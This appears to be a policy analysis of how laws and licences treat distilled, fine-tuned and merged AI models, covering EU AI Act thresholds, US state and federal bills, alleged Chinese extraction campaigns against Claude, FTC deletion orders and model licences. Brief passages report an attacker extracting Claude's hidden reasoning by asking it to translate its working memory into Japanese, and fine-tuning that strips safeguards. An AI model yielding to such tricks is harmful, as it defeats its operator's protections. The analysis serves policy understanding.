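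These sums leave out the compute P used to generate the answers. Whether that compute should be included depends on the class of model. For a model without systemic risk, the European Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the weights, which excludes generating the answers. For a model with systemic risk, and for deciding whether a model belongs in that class, it counts cumulative compute, which includes generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible. This applies even to discarded data, so a firm that generates 100 answers and trains on the best 10 must count the compute used for all 100.

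This rule would do little to catch distillation, because generating the student's training data takes little compute compared with training its base model. Running a model takes roughly two operations per weight per token. If P uses a trillion weights for each token, writing 4 billion tokens takes about 8 × 10^21 operations. That is ten times as much as training the student on them, but it hardly changes the total when added to the base model's 3.5 × 10^24. The student would reach 10^25 only if the firm threw away about 800 answers for every one it kept. The firm would also have to guess P's size, which the developer keeps secret, yet the Commission asks for estimates that the provider believes are accurate to within 30 per cent.

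The compute used to train P would make a difference, but the Commission's list of what providers need not count includes "compute used to train parent model(s) used in distillation". If that compute counted, every model distilled from P would immediately cross 10^25, however small it was. Providers also need not count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because a developer may be unable to tell such data from other public text. If somebody posted P's 800,000 answers on a website, the compute used to generate them would no longer count toward the cumulative total either.

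The second firm, which distilled P into S, is S's provider in any case because it trained the base model itself. If its base was the one in the example, S is a general-purpose model, but its training compute is well below 10^25 FLOP. Since the firm publishes the weights, it can avoid most of the paperwork by using a free and open-source licence, charging nothing and publishing the required information about the model. It would still need a copyright policy and a summary of its training data. Another firm that distilled P in exactly the same way, but into a base model it had downloaded, would be a modifier far below the one-third threshold and would probably have no obligations.

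F's maker also avoids the duties, at about one six-thousandth of the threshold. He may have a second defence, because the Act covers only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, which can include free models.

Averaging two models of this size to make M takes about 10^11 operations, a ten-trillionth of the threshold, so the second hobbyist does not come close to becoming a provider. But the Commission also wants a merged model's cumulative compute to include the compute used to train all the models merged into it. Two models of 6 × 10^24 operations each, neither presumed to carry systemic risk, would then produce a model of 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is presumed to carry it. The Act would presume that M was among the most advanced models in the world, yet M would have no new provider under the one-third test. The Commission has not explained how the two rules fit together,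 and it may not have had hobbyists in mind.

### Relief for models like one already assessed

Firms can show that they comply with the Act by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk. It lets a developer skip the independent outside evaluation that the code otherwise expects if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, usually one that has been through the full assessment. To qualify, the developer must have found no materially different ways for the new model to cause harm and must know of no difference in design or safeguards that would raise the risk. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on benchmarks of the relevant dangerous abilities.

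If P's developer distils P into a smaller model for sale, the smaller model will often qualify. The developer can then rely on P's good test results for the smaller model, although it still has to check that the two are alike. An outsider such as the second firm would struggle to use this route, because it knows only P's answers and the code also requires a firm to know the reference model well, including its design and safeguards.

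### The American definitions

California and New York also rely on compute, but they tie it to the person who uses it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. A frontier developer is someone who has trained or begun to train such a model and "has used, or intends to use" that much computing on it. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which replaced the original RAISE Act and its distillation clause, has the same definitions almost word for word.

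F is not a frontier model under these laws, since S's total is about a thirtieth of 10^26 operations and the hobbyist added very little. The case is harder when a hobbyist fine-tunes an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. The result probably is a frontier model, because the original run counts towards its total. But the hobbyist used perhaps 10^21 operations himself, so he is not a frontier developer and has no duties. The original developer keeps its duties for the model it released.

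The same wording can leave a frontier model with no frontier developer. Suppose one firm trains an open-weight model with 9 × 10^25 operations, and a second, unrelated firm trains it further with 2 × 10^25. The finished model's total of 1.1 × 10^26 is over the threshold, but neither firm has used that much. A court might stretch the definition to cover the second firm, which at least knows the total, but the words "has used" weigh against that reading. A single firm that did both steps would plainly be covered.

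Both states add a second tier for large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million including affiliates. In California, these developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which must explain how they decide that a modified model has changed enough to need a new disclosure. All frontier developers must publish a short report before releasing a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one, and must report critical safety incidents. The California Legislature encourages them to report incidents with lesser models too, but does not require it. If P's developer distilled P into a model trained with 10^24 operations, it would normally be encouraged, but not required, to report an accident with the smaller model.

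The proposed federal *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) uses the same figure of 10^26 and counts later fine-tuning in the same way, but it omits California's clause about what the developer has used or intends to use. It defines a frontier developer as an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" above the line. Someone could argue that a firm that fine-tunes a 2 × 10^26 model meets this definition, because it has trained a frontier model and the original run counts towards the quantity. The sponsors probably don't want that result, since one of them, Scott Franklin, described the bill as aimed at a handful of companies (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Adding California's clause would resolve the ambiguity.

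Even on the broad reading, a small firm would avoid the heavier duties. The bill defines a large frontier developer as one that, with its affiliates, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. The thresholds for a very large developer are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, and licensed outside organisations would also assess these companies. A developer must meet both thresholds for a tier, so a start-up that had spent $3 billion but earned $20 million would not count as a large developer.

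The bill also addresses derivatives through duties on the parent model's developer. It defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a model is deployed that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Two of its examples, switching on a fine-tuning service and releasing the weights, let other people make derivatives. P's developer would have to consider the hobbyists when it took either step, but the hobbyists would have no duties.

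The bill is far from becoming law. It went to House committees on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026), and *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that no AI bill had reached the House floor.

### Regulating the firm instead of the model

Some people would take this reasoning further and base duties on the developer alone. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, proposes that duties begin when a company spends a large sum on AI research in a year, such as $1 billion. American law already regulates banks and insurers at the company level, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers. Banks' and insurers' products change quickly, and a failure anywhere in the firm can make a safe product dangerous, whereas a drug stays much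 the same once it has left the factory.

One difficulty Ball and Ramakrishnan see with model-based rules is deciding what counts as a new model, since developers fine-tune old models, combine them and connect them to other software. A rule that demands fresh disclosures for every small adjustment is unworkable, and a rule that tries to list the adjustments that matter will soon list the wrong ones. They would have the company report at regular intervals on any dangerous new abilities in anything it is training, storing or running, and report in between if it makes a decision likely to increase the danger substantially. Whether the company called the result a new model, an update or a derivative would make no legal difference.

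Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a form of descent that involves neither weights nor outputs, in which a developer uses a regulated model to discover a better model design, then trains a new model with that design using far less compute than the threshold. They ask whether the new model should count as regulated too, whether the answer changes if human researchers did much of the work, and whether the status passes to the next design that the new model discovers. Anyone drafting a descent-based law would have to answer these questions, since AI systems now do a good share of the research at leading developers. Under a rule about firms, the questions don't arise as long as the work stays in one company.

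Ball and Ramakrishnan's main objection to model-based rules is that training compute is becoming a poor proxy for a model's abilities and risks. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which reasons at length before it answers, and a much smaller version, o1-mini, which could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics. They consider it almost certain that o1-mini fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations in California's vetoed bill. CSET's claim about compute and ability was limited to models of a given type, and o1 was a new type. A student model trained on a stronger model's answers similarly weakens the claim, because it benefits from compute that is not counted in its own total.

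Firm-based rules handle that problem well when the distiller is rich. If the second firm spends $2 billion a year on AI, it owes duties for everything it makes, including S, even though distilling S cost a few thousand dollars. Compute-based laws would not cover S, whoever made it. A firm might try to avoid these duties by dividing its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and regulators have long experience with that tactic, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect it to be obvious in an industry with so few large companies.

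Rules about firms fail when the distiller is small, as Ball and Ramakrishnan admit. If dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, they expect that rules for the largest companies will still be necessary but may not be enough, and they write that they have no "very good answer" for the rest. They mention strict limits on using or possessing powerful models, which they think would threaten personal liberty and might not work, and heavy spending to make power grids and other infrastructure harder to attack. California's legislators wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies with SB 53, but they accepted in its opening findings that those companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need another law.

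### Small changes with large effects

A model can be changed a great deal with little compute. Researchers have removed safeguards by fine-tuning on a handful of examples, and training on small sets of a teacher model's answers has made student models much better at reasoning. A test that excludes anything below 6 trillion tokens will miss nearly all such changes.

The European Commission gives several reasons for setting a high threshold. It intends the obligations for changes big enough to matter to regulators and to businesses that build on a model. It also reasons that a modification using a third of the original compute will have used a great deal of new data, which makes a separate copyright policy and data summary worth having. It made the threshold relative so that people who modify small and large models would be treated alike, since the same new data takes more compute on a larger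 model. In its published answers about the guidelines, the Commission says it wants the vast majority of developers to build on existing models without excessive burden. It accepts that few modifications may meet the threshold today and calls the test forward-looking.

These are decent reasons for sparing a hobbyist the paperwork, but much weaker reasons for thinking that changes below a third are harmless. Equal treatment of large and small models, for example, concerns fairness between modifiers, not danger.

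The Commission also argues, more convincingly, that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how a very large modification will change a model's systemic risk, so the modifier has to assess it. The original provider can largely foresee the effects of small modifications. If a few hundred examples can remove a model's safeguards, the provider can cheaply test for this before release. One careful test then covers thousands of hobbyists who might make the same change. On this view, the law does deal with small changes, by making the original provider responsible for them.

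That works only if someone is responsible for each change, but *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, finds that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who is responsible for changes below the threshold. The implication seems to be that the original provider is, unless the modifier markets the result under its own name. But a modifier has no legal duty to tell the provider what it changed, so Orrick advises providers to require this by contract.

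Orrick also points out that the guidelines leave open whether one modifier's successive changes add up, and recommends keeping a running total. The problem is worse when different developers modify a model in turn. For example, starting from the 32-billion-weight base, three developers could each train the previous model with another 10^24 operations. Together they would add nearly nine-tenths of the original compute, and the final model may have little in common with the first. Yet none of them would become a provider, because each would have used less than a third of the compute behind the model they started from.

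The argument from foresight applies poorly to distilled models. P's developer can test what happens when someone fine-tunes P, but it doesn't control S's base model, other training data or safeguards. S's developer controls all of these, but it has no duty to assess systemic risk because S's training compute is below 10^25 FLOP. Each firm could reasonably say that the other was responsible for S's dangers.

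The Commission can still designate S as a model with systemic risk without counting compute or proving descent. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, if S's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The second firm would then owe the full set of duties from the day it learned of the decision, but that would be too late for copies of S already downloaded.

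## The case for punishing unauthorised extraction instead

Neither descent-based duties nor compute thresholds depend on how the second firm got P's answers. Suppose P's developer distils P into a smaller model for sale, a university distils it with the developer's permission, and the second firm distils it through 5,000 accounts opened in false names. All three use the same technique, but only the second firm lies about who it is and breaks the rules of access. Some people think the law should punish the firm for that and put no duties on S, F or M.

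A duty based on descent would make the hobbyist who made F answer for conduct he could not have discovered, even though he fine-tuned a public model and deceived nobody. Punishing unauthorised extraction instead would spare him, and lawmakers would not have to define a derivative or decide how many generations to cover.

Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, wants the US government to sanction Chinese labs for "industrial-scale fraud" but not for distillation, which every AI lab uses. A ban on the technique would be unenforceable, because any customer can save a model's answers and turn them into training data. Confining American developers to models that nobody could distil would protect two or three frontier labs and harm everyone else. Fedasiuk expects even successful enforcement only to slow Chinese labs, since they also do serious engineering of their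 own.

Extraction is also easier to detect early than descent is to prove later. P's developer can see who opened each account, how they paid and what they asked while the second firm is still collecting answers. Once S appears, the developer may have little new evidence beyond S itself.

### What American firms and officials allege

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of running over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the labs allegedly went through resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and hid the labs' requests among those of unrelated customers.

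MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the traffic. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours. DeepSeek's share was under 1 per cent, but it used some of its requests to have Claude grade answers to guide reinforcement learning. New York's repealed clause on distillation covered only supervised learning, so it might have missed that use.

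OpenAI had made similar accusations eleven days earlier, in a memo to the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026), testimony to the same committee, quotes the memo's description of "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines". OpenAI reported suspicious activity by several major Chinese developers and some university labs. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, OpenAI also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically and used third-party routers to get around its access restrictions.

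In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest extraction campaign it knew of, in a letter that Reuters saw (AsiaOne, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, 2026). The dispute grew after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Within a week Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, threatened sanctions against Chinese labs that had built their models on "theft", and mentioned watermarks as evidence. The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable to build K3 (Johnson, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, 2026). A White House official also said that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips, a claim Nvidia's chief executive disputed (Stan, *White House*, 2026).

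On 8 September, US agencies including the National Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). The same week, Anthropic published new figures counting nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns, according to the Ukrainian news article *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic attributed 151 million of these exchanges, between May and July, to Alibaba.

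| Accused lab | Exchanges with Claude | When Anthropic gave the figure | What the lab allegedly wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | February 2026 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies that would pass censorship |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | February 2026 | Coding, tool use, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | February 2026 | Coding, tool use |
| Alibaba | 151 million | September 2026 | Step-by-step reasoning |

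Anthropic normally shows customers only a summary of Claude's reasoning. One attacker got around this by asking Claude to translate its working memory into Japanese. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) lists other methods from the September report, including stolen credit cards, illegally obtained access keys, and transcripts that labs bought from resellers. Some labs silently passed their own customers' requests to Claude.

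Closing accounts has not ended the practice. In July Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, said the company was closing accounts involved in distillation "on the order of millions of accounts per week" (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). All these counts come from Anthropic's own monitoring, so better detection may explain part of the rise since February.

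### The evidence and the replies

In February Anthropic said it had identified the labs with "high confidence" from internet addresses, data attached to requests, and infrastructure, and that other companies had corroborated some of its findings. It said it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. Its post includes one approximate example of a prompt but none of the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check the attribution.

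Google has reported similar attempts on its Gemini models. Several companies and the US government describe the same methods, so the campaigns very likely happened. There is much less evidence about their results. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, written after the first accusations, notes that the public debate had relied on disclosures by the targeted companies, which did not establish how much any Chinese lab depended on distillation. EconoTimes finds the same gap in September's disclosures. Anthropic's logs might prove that Moonshot collected Claude's answers, but showing that K3 learned from them would require evidence about K3's training or behaviour.

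China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the White House's accusations against Moonshot. The ministry said the American actions "lack any actual evidence, have no legal backing", and amount to a double standard, according to CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. It added that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. CSET points out that the ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that distillation was common in both countries. The ministry did not address the alleged false accounts, which are the actual offence in Fedasiuk's argument.

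The ministry also argued that Chinese models are released too soon after American ones to depend on them. This is somewhat persuasive for K3, because Anthropic had switched Fable 5 off for the second half of June and Moonshot released K3 in mid-July. But a short gap does not rule out distillation. Alibaba's alleged campaign averaged about 1.6 million exchanges a day, enough to collect the 800,000 answers in the earlier example in about half a day.

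Chen and Zhang (2026) covered the June letter for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment at the time. They quoted Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a widely used technique and the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

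### The April memorandum and the House bill

On 23 April 2026 Kratsios signed NSTM-4, a White House memorandum to federal agencies on what it calls adversarial distillation. According to the summary in Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, this involves coordinated use of proxy accounts and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions). The memorandum commits the administration to share information with American developers, help them coordinate, and work with them on best practices. As for punishment, the administration promises only to "explore a range of measures". IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a think tank memo, calls for specific accountability mechanisms to supplement NSTM-4.

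Developers need help coordinating because they worry that sharing information about attackers could break antitrust law. Just Security argues that narrow sharing would probably survive a legal challenge, but cautious company lawyers will limit it until the government issues clearer guidance.

Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar had introduced a bill eight days before the memorandum, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8283. As introduced, it defines a "model extraction attack" as unauthorised extraction of a closed American model's capabilities to replicate, develop, train or improve another model. The querying must also meet at least one of these conditions:

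- it gets around technical, contractual or geographic limits on access;
- it uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials;
- it breaks terms of service that specifically forbid using the outputs to train another model.

Under the bill, training that complies with the terms, or that the owner has authorised, is not an attack. Whether distillation is lawful therefore depends on what the parent model's developer has agreed to.

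Under the bill, the State Department would have 180 days to identify attackers and the resellers that supply them with accounts, and would publish a list of the attackers. A government committee would then vote on whether to put these organisations on the Entity List. The president could also freeze their property under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that underlies most US sanctions. The bill doesn't make extraction itself a crime. Its penalties apply to people who violate the sanctions, for example by doing business with a blocked lab. Wilful violations under the 1977 act carry up to 20 years in prison.

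The House Foreign Affairs Committee amended the bill and approved it 43–0 in April, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), a bill tracker. In June, FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, pressed Congress to include it in the annual defence bill. In mid-November, Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) still urged Congress to pass it.

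A more modest bill followed in October. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the bill would have NIST, the US standards agency, write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define such an attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing among developers of open models.

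### Threats and actual penalties

The administration could act without a new law. Just Security proposes starting with Entity List designations for DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. For these, the government would need only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that a company has acted against US security or foreign policy interests. If the labs continued the extraction, the president could bar American cloud companies from renting them computing power for training and freeze the assets of the executives, researchers and resellers involved. Freezing the labs' own property would come last, to give them a reason to stop before then.

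As of early December 2026, the US government appears to have imposed no sanctions or Entity List designations for distillation. Hansen was still calling for them in mid-November. The Commerce Department put Zhipu, another Chinese developer, on the Entity List in January 2025, but that was for helping to modernise China's military.

A new Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' access to large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centres by requiring licences. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expected the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost that access. The rule applies to Chinese companies generally, including labs that have never queried Claude.

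American developers' own defences may have done more to prevent extraction than the government's threats. The Business Times cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation had helped delay GLM-5.5, the next flagship model from Zhipu, also called Z.AI. This is one anonymous account, but it suggests that preventing extraction can work better than punishing it.

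Sanctions are better suited to punishing unauthorised extraction than to enforcing inherited obligations, because the targets are mostly large labs that need American chips, and enforcement does not require pursuing hobbyists. However, China could retaliate, and Just Security identifies China's control over critical minerals as the most serious risk.

### Whether a breach of contract should be enough

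In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, an article for the Center for Data Innovation, Maldonado supports H.R. 8283 but objects that its definition relies too heavily on terms of service. Those terms are private contracts that differ between companies, change often, and can forbid conduct that poses little or no security risk. Maldonado would have the definition require both deliberate account fraud and a systematic effort to extract a model's capabilities.

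The difference matters for a firm that distils P openly. In every case below, the second firm is foreign and trains S on the same answers.

| How the firm gets P's answers | An attack under H.R. 8283 as introduced? | Covered by Maldonado's test? |
|---|---|---|
| Pays for access in its own name, and P's terms allow training | No | No |
| Pays for access in its own name, and P's terms forbid training | Yes | No |
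| Uses thousands of accounts in false names | Yes | Yes |
| Downloads answers that a customer has posted online | Probably not, because the firm queried nothing | No |

In the second case, P's developer could expose the firm to federal sanctions, or remove that exposure, by editing a web page. The bill's definition of an "entity of concern" includes any foreign person who conducts an extraction attack, not only Chinese or Russian ones, so it could cover a French company that trains on P's answers under its own name. The objection about American overreach abroad therefore applies here too, though the French company would at least have agreed to the terms it broke.

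Maldonado also wants explicit protection for academic research, open-source development and legitimate security testing, since a researcher who sends many similar prompts to study a model's flaws may look like a distiller. Maldonado asks the government to publish a summary of the evidence behind each name on the list of attackers. Otherwise, the list would probably rely on what AI companies had told the government, and Maldonado worries that a wrongly accused lab would have little to challenge.

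Narrowing the offence makes it fairer but doesn't address what S can do. If S has P's hacking abilities, it is equally dangerous in all four cases, but only one of them involves the fraud that Maldonado wants to punish. Someone who supports duties on S on safety grounds will see little reason to make those duties depend on whether the second firm used its real name.

A penalty on one lab also does little about models that others have already built from its work. A recent analysis by the Research Institute for Democracy, Society and Emerging Technology, cited in Just Security, found that other Chinese labs were adopting extracted capabilities through published designs and open-weight releases. Controls on named organisations cannot easily keep up with that spread. Supporters of this approach can answer that governments should test dangerous models whatever their origin, and that punishing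 fraud is a separate task. But they then need another law to cover S, which the compute thresholds in current laws would usually miss.

### Whether the penalty depends on proof of descent

Punishing extraction avoids questions of lineage only if the penalty falls on the firm that extracted the answers. A penalty on that firm's model, S, would require proof that S was trained on them. P's developer might prove from its records that the second firm collected 800,000 answers under false names, but the firm could have discarded them, used them only for testing, or trained a different model on them.

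H.R. 8283 as introduced doesn't require officials to determine whether one model learned from another. Whether querying counts as an attack depends on its purpose, which officials may infer from its volume, pattern and concentration on particular abilities, from coordination between accounts, and from how closely it tracks another model's development. Anthropic made this kind of inference when it compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with MiniMax's public product plans. A lab could therefore be put on the public list even if none of its released models had learned anything from Claude. That is defensible for an offence of fraudulent access, because the fraud is complete once the lab has the answers.

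Descent matters again when officials want to act against a particular model. If the government wanted to restrict K3 because Moonshot had built it from Fable's answers, it would have to show that K3 was built that way or restrict all of Moonshot's models. The severity of a penalty may also depend on descent. Just Security recommends that the bill's assessments establish what part distillation plays in each lab's development so that the government can adjust its response.

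Blocking sanctions would avoid the problem crudely, by covering all the second firm's property under American jurisdiction, including models not derived from P. Just Security expects hard questions for American companies that have built products on open-weight models from a blocked lab. The 1977 sanctions act also restricts the president's power to regulate trade in "informational materials", an exemption that federal judges relied on in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. Whether a file of weights counts as informational material is unclear. F is also a difficult case because the hobbyist owns it but almost all of its content came from the second firm.

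### Orders to delete a model

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has required companies to destroy models because of the data used to build them. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had deceptively collected data from Facebook users, to delete the data and any algorithms derived from it. The company was bankrupt and did not contest the case.

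The FTC's 2021 settlement with Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, is closer to the case of S. The company had told users it would not apply facial recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on, but for most users it was on by default. It combined faces from their photos with public datasets to train recognition technology that it offered to other businesses. Under the settlement, Everalbum had to delete the models it developed with users' photos, even though it had also trained them on other data. In 2022 the FTC reached a similar settlement with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over an app that had collected children's data without proper parental consent.

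These orders are themselves a kind of descent rule. The FTC didn't have to show that Everalbum's models were dangerous, only that the company had misled the people whose photos it used. The settlement set no minimum share of training data or compute threshold. If the same approach applied to distillation, the second firm would have to delete S because it was trained on P's answers, even if they played only a small part.

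Proving descent was easier for the FTC because it could make the company do most of the tracing. Everalbum knew which models it had trained on which photos and had to confirm the deletion under oath. Investigators could similarly demand an American distiller's training records and interview its engineers, but a lab in China could ignore the demand. The FTC would also need a new theory of harm, because its cases mostly concerned consumers' personal data, whereas P's answers, if anyone owns them, belong to a business or its customers. Most of the companies settled, so courts have had little chance to decide how far the FTC's power extends.

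Deletion works best while the wrongdoer has the only copy. In 2023 the FTC required Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used facial recognition on shoppers, to delete the images and any models developed from them, and to tell third parties that had received them to do the same. A similar order could make the second firm remove S from its website and ask Hugging Face to take down its copy. The order wouldn't bind the hobbyist, who was not a party to the case. F may retain much of what S learned from P, but the government would need a separate case to have F deleted, against someone who had done nothing wrong.

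American developers have their own reason to be wary of this remedy. Johnson notes that they face multiple lawsuits from media organisations, artists and others who say the companies trained models on their work without permission or payment. If courts required developers to destroy any model trained on unlawfully obtained material, P's developer might have to delete P.

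## The case for leaving derivatives to licences

A developer who releases a model can already use its licence to impose duties on people who build other models from it. Meta did this with its Llama models and Google with its open-weight Gemma models. Other developers set almost no terms. People who favour leaving derivatives to licences think whoever paid for the training should choose the terms.

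Much of the appeal is that licences can spare small makers the burden of public duties while still binding large companies. Meta requires separate permission only from companies with more than 700 million monthly users, and Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 adds a duty only for businesses with very large audiences or revenues. The hobbyist who made F could never have trained a base model himself, but if he dislikes one developer's terms, he can build on another's model.

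That choice puts pressure on companies that release models. In spring 2026 Google dropped its own terms and released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence, so that developers building on it would not have to "navigate prescriptive terms of service". In *Gemma 4*, its launch post, Google wrote that it had listened to those developers' feedback. Meta followed in August with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-weight model distilled from its own Muse model and also released under Apache 2.0, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Glimmer resembles S, except that the parent's owner did the distilling. Anyone can build on Glimmer with little obligation to Meta beyond including a notice.

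Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published a long essay the same day. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reports his argument that American developers face disadvantages against Chinese rivals, including in training data, and that policy should reduce those barriers. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) contrasts this with the position of OpenAI and Anthropic, which have lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation. Each company's position suits its business, since Meta was trying to catch up with the two firms whose models others most want to copy.

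### Which terms reach the next model

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) binds anyone who uses or distributes "any portion or element" of the model. It therefore also covers fine-tunes of fine-tunes, because each one contains part of Llama. Whoever distributes a fine-tune must include a copy of the agreement, display "Built with Llama" prominently, and start the model's name with "Llama". DeepSeek did not follow this naming rule when it called its Llama-based models DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama. The maker of a fine-tune owns the modifications, but must delete the Llama files if Meta ends the licence over a breach.

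Meta applies the 700-million-user limit once, based on a company's users in the month before Llama 4's release, so a start-up that grows past it later keeps its rights. The limit also covers models fine-tuned from Llama, so a company above the limit cannot avoid it by downloading a hobbyist's version. The limit does not apply to a company that receives Llama as part of a finished product for end users.

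Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* applies to fine-tunes as well. It forbids, for example, using Llama to operate critical infrastructure such as a power grid. It also withholds the rights to Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people and companies based in the European Union. A hobbyist in Lyon is not allowed to fine-tune one, although the AI Act would put no duties on him for doing so.

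With Llama 2, Meta (2023) forbade licensees to use the model's outputs to improve any other large language model. Since Llama 3.1, it has allowed this, provided that the new model's name begins with "Llama". Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains that a model trained only on Llama's answers might not incorporate Llama, so its maker need not display "Built with Llama". On that reading, the maker need not pass on the licence agreement either, and anyone who then fine-tunes the model seems to owe Meta nothing.

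Google went further in its earlier *Gemma Terms of Use*, which still govern models before Gemma 4. They define "Model Derivatives" to include any model made by transferring patterns from Gemma's weights or outputs "in order to cause that model to perform similarly to Gemma", and name training on synthetic data as one way of doing this. Because the definition depends on purpose, it covers a firm that sets out to imitate Gemma but not a developer who picks up stray Gemma answers from the web. Anyone who distributes a derivative must give recipients Google's terms and write the use restrictions into their own licence as "an enforceable provision". The recipients must do the same in turn.

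These terms give Google considerable power over other developers' models. If a developer breaches them, Google can end the agreement, and the developer must then delete both Gemma and the derivatives, much as the FTC made Everalbum delete its models. Google also reserves the right to change the list of forbidden uses in its *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy*, so a hobbyist's duties could grow after he has published a model. The *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use* apply the same wide definition of a derivative to Google's medical models.

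Google's definition closely follows one in the Responsible AI Licences (RAIL), which developers designed to keep models free to share while forbidding harmful uses. The version released with the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 forbids uses such as giving medical advice and predicting whether someone will commit a crime. It covers distilled models in nearly the same words as Gemma's terms and has the same requirement to pass on the restrictions. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (2025) found RAIL licences on 12.1 per cent of almost 650,000 licensed models on Hugging Face, and ordinary open-source licences on 61.5 per cent.

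Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under the short, permissive MIT licence, with one paragraph added. A company that uses the model "or any derivative works thereof" in a commercial product must prominently display "Kimi K2" on the product's interface if it has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Maffulli (2025), in *A new kind of badgeware license?*, raised this paragraph on an open-source licensing mailing list. In reply, Duan (2025) asked what "derivative works" meant and whether the paragraph would cover someone who had Kimi clean a dataset and then trained a separate model on it. The added paragraph answers neither question. Moonshot changed its terms a year later for Kimi K3 (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*).

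Ordinary MIT and Apache licences require anyone who passes on a model to keep the licence text and copyright notices. They do not restrict what anyone does with the model or mention models trained on its outputs.

| Licence | What the maker of a fine-tune owes | What the maker of a model trained only on outputs owes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Copy of the agreement, "Built with Llama", "Llama" in the name, use policy | "Llama" at the start of the name |
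| Gemma before version 4 | Copy of the terms, use restrictions passed on | The same, if the aim was to perform like Gemma |
| RAIL, as used for Stable Diffusion | Copy of the licence, use restrictions passed on | The same, if the aim was to perform like the parent |
| Kimi K2 | MIT notice, plus the Kimi name on very large products | Unclear |
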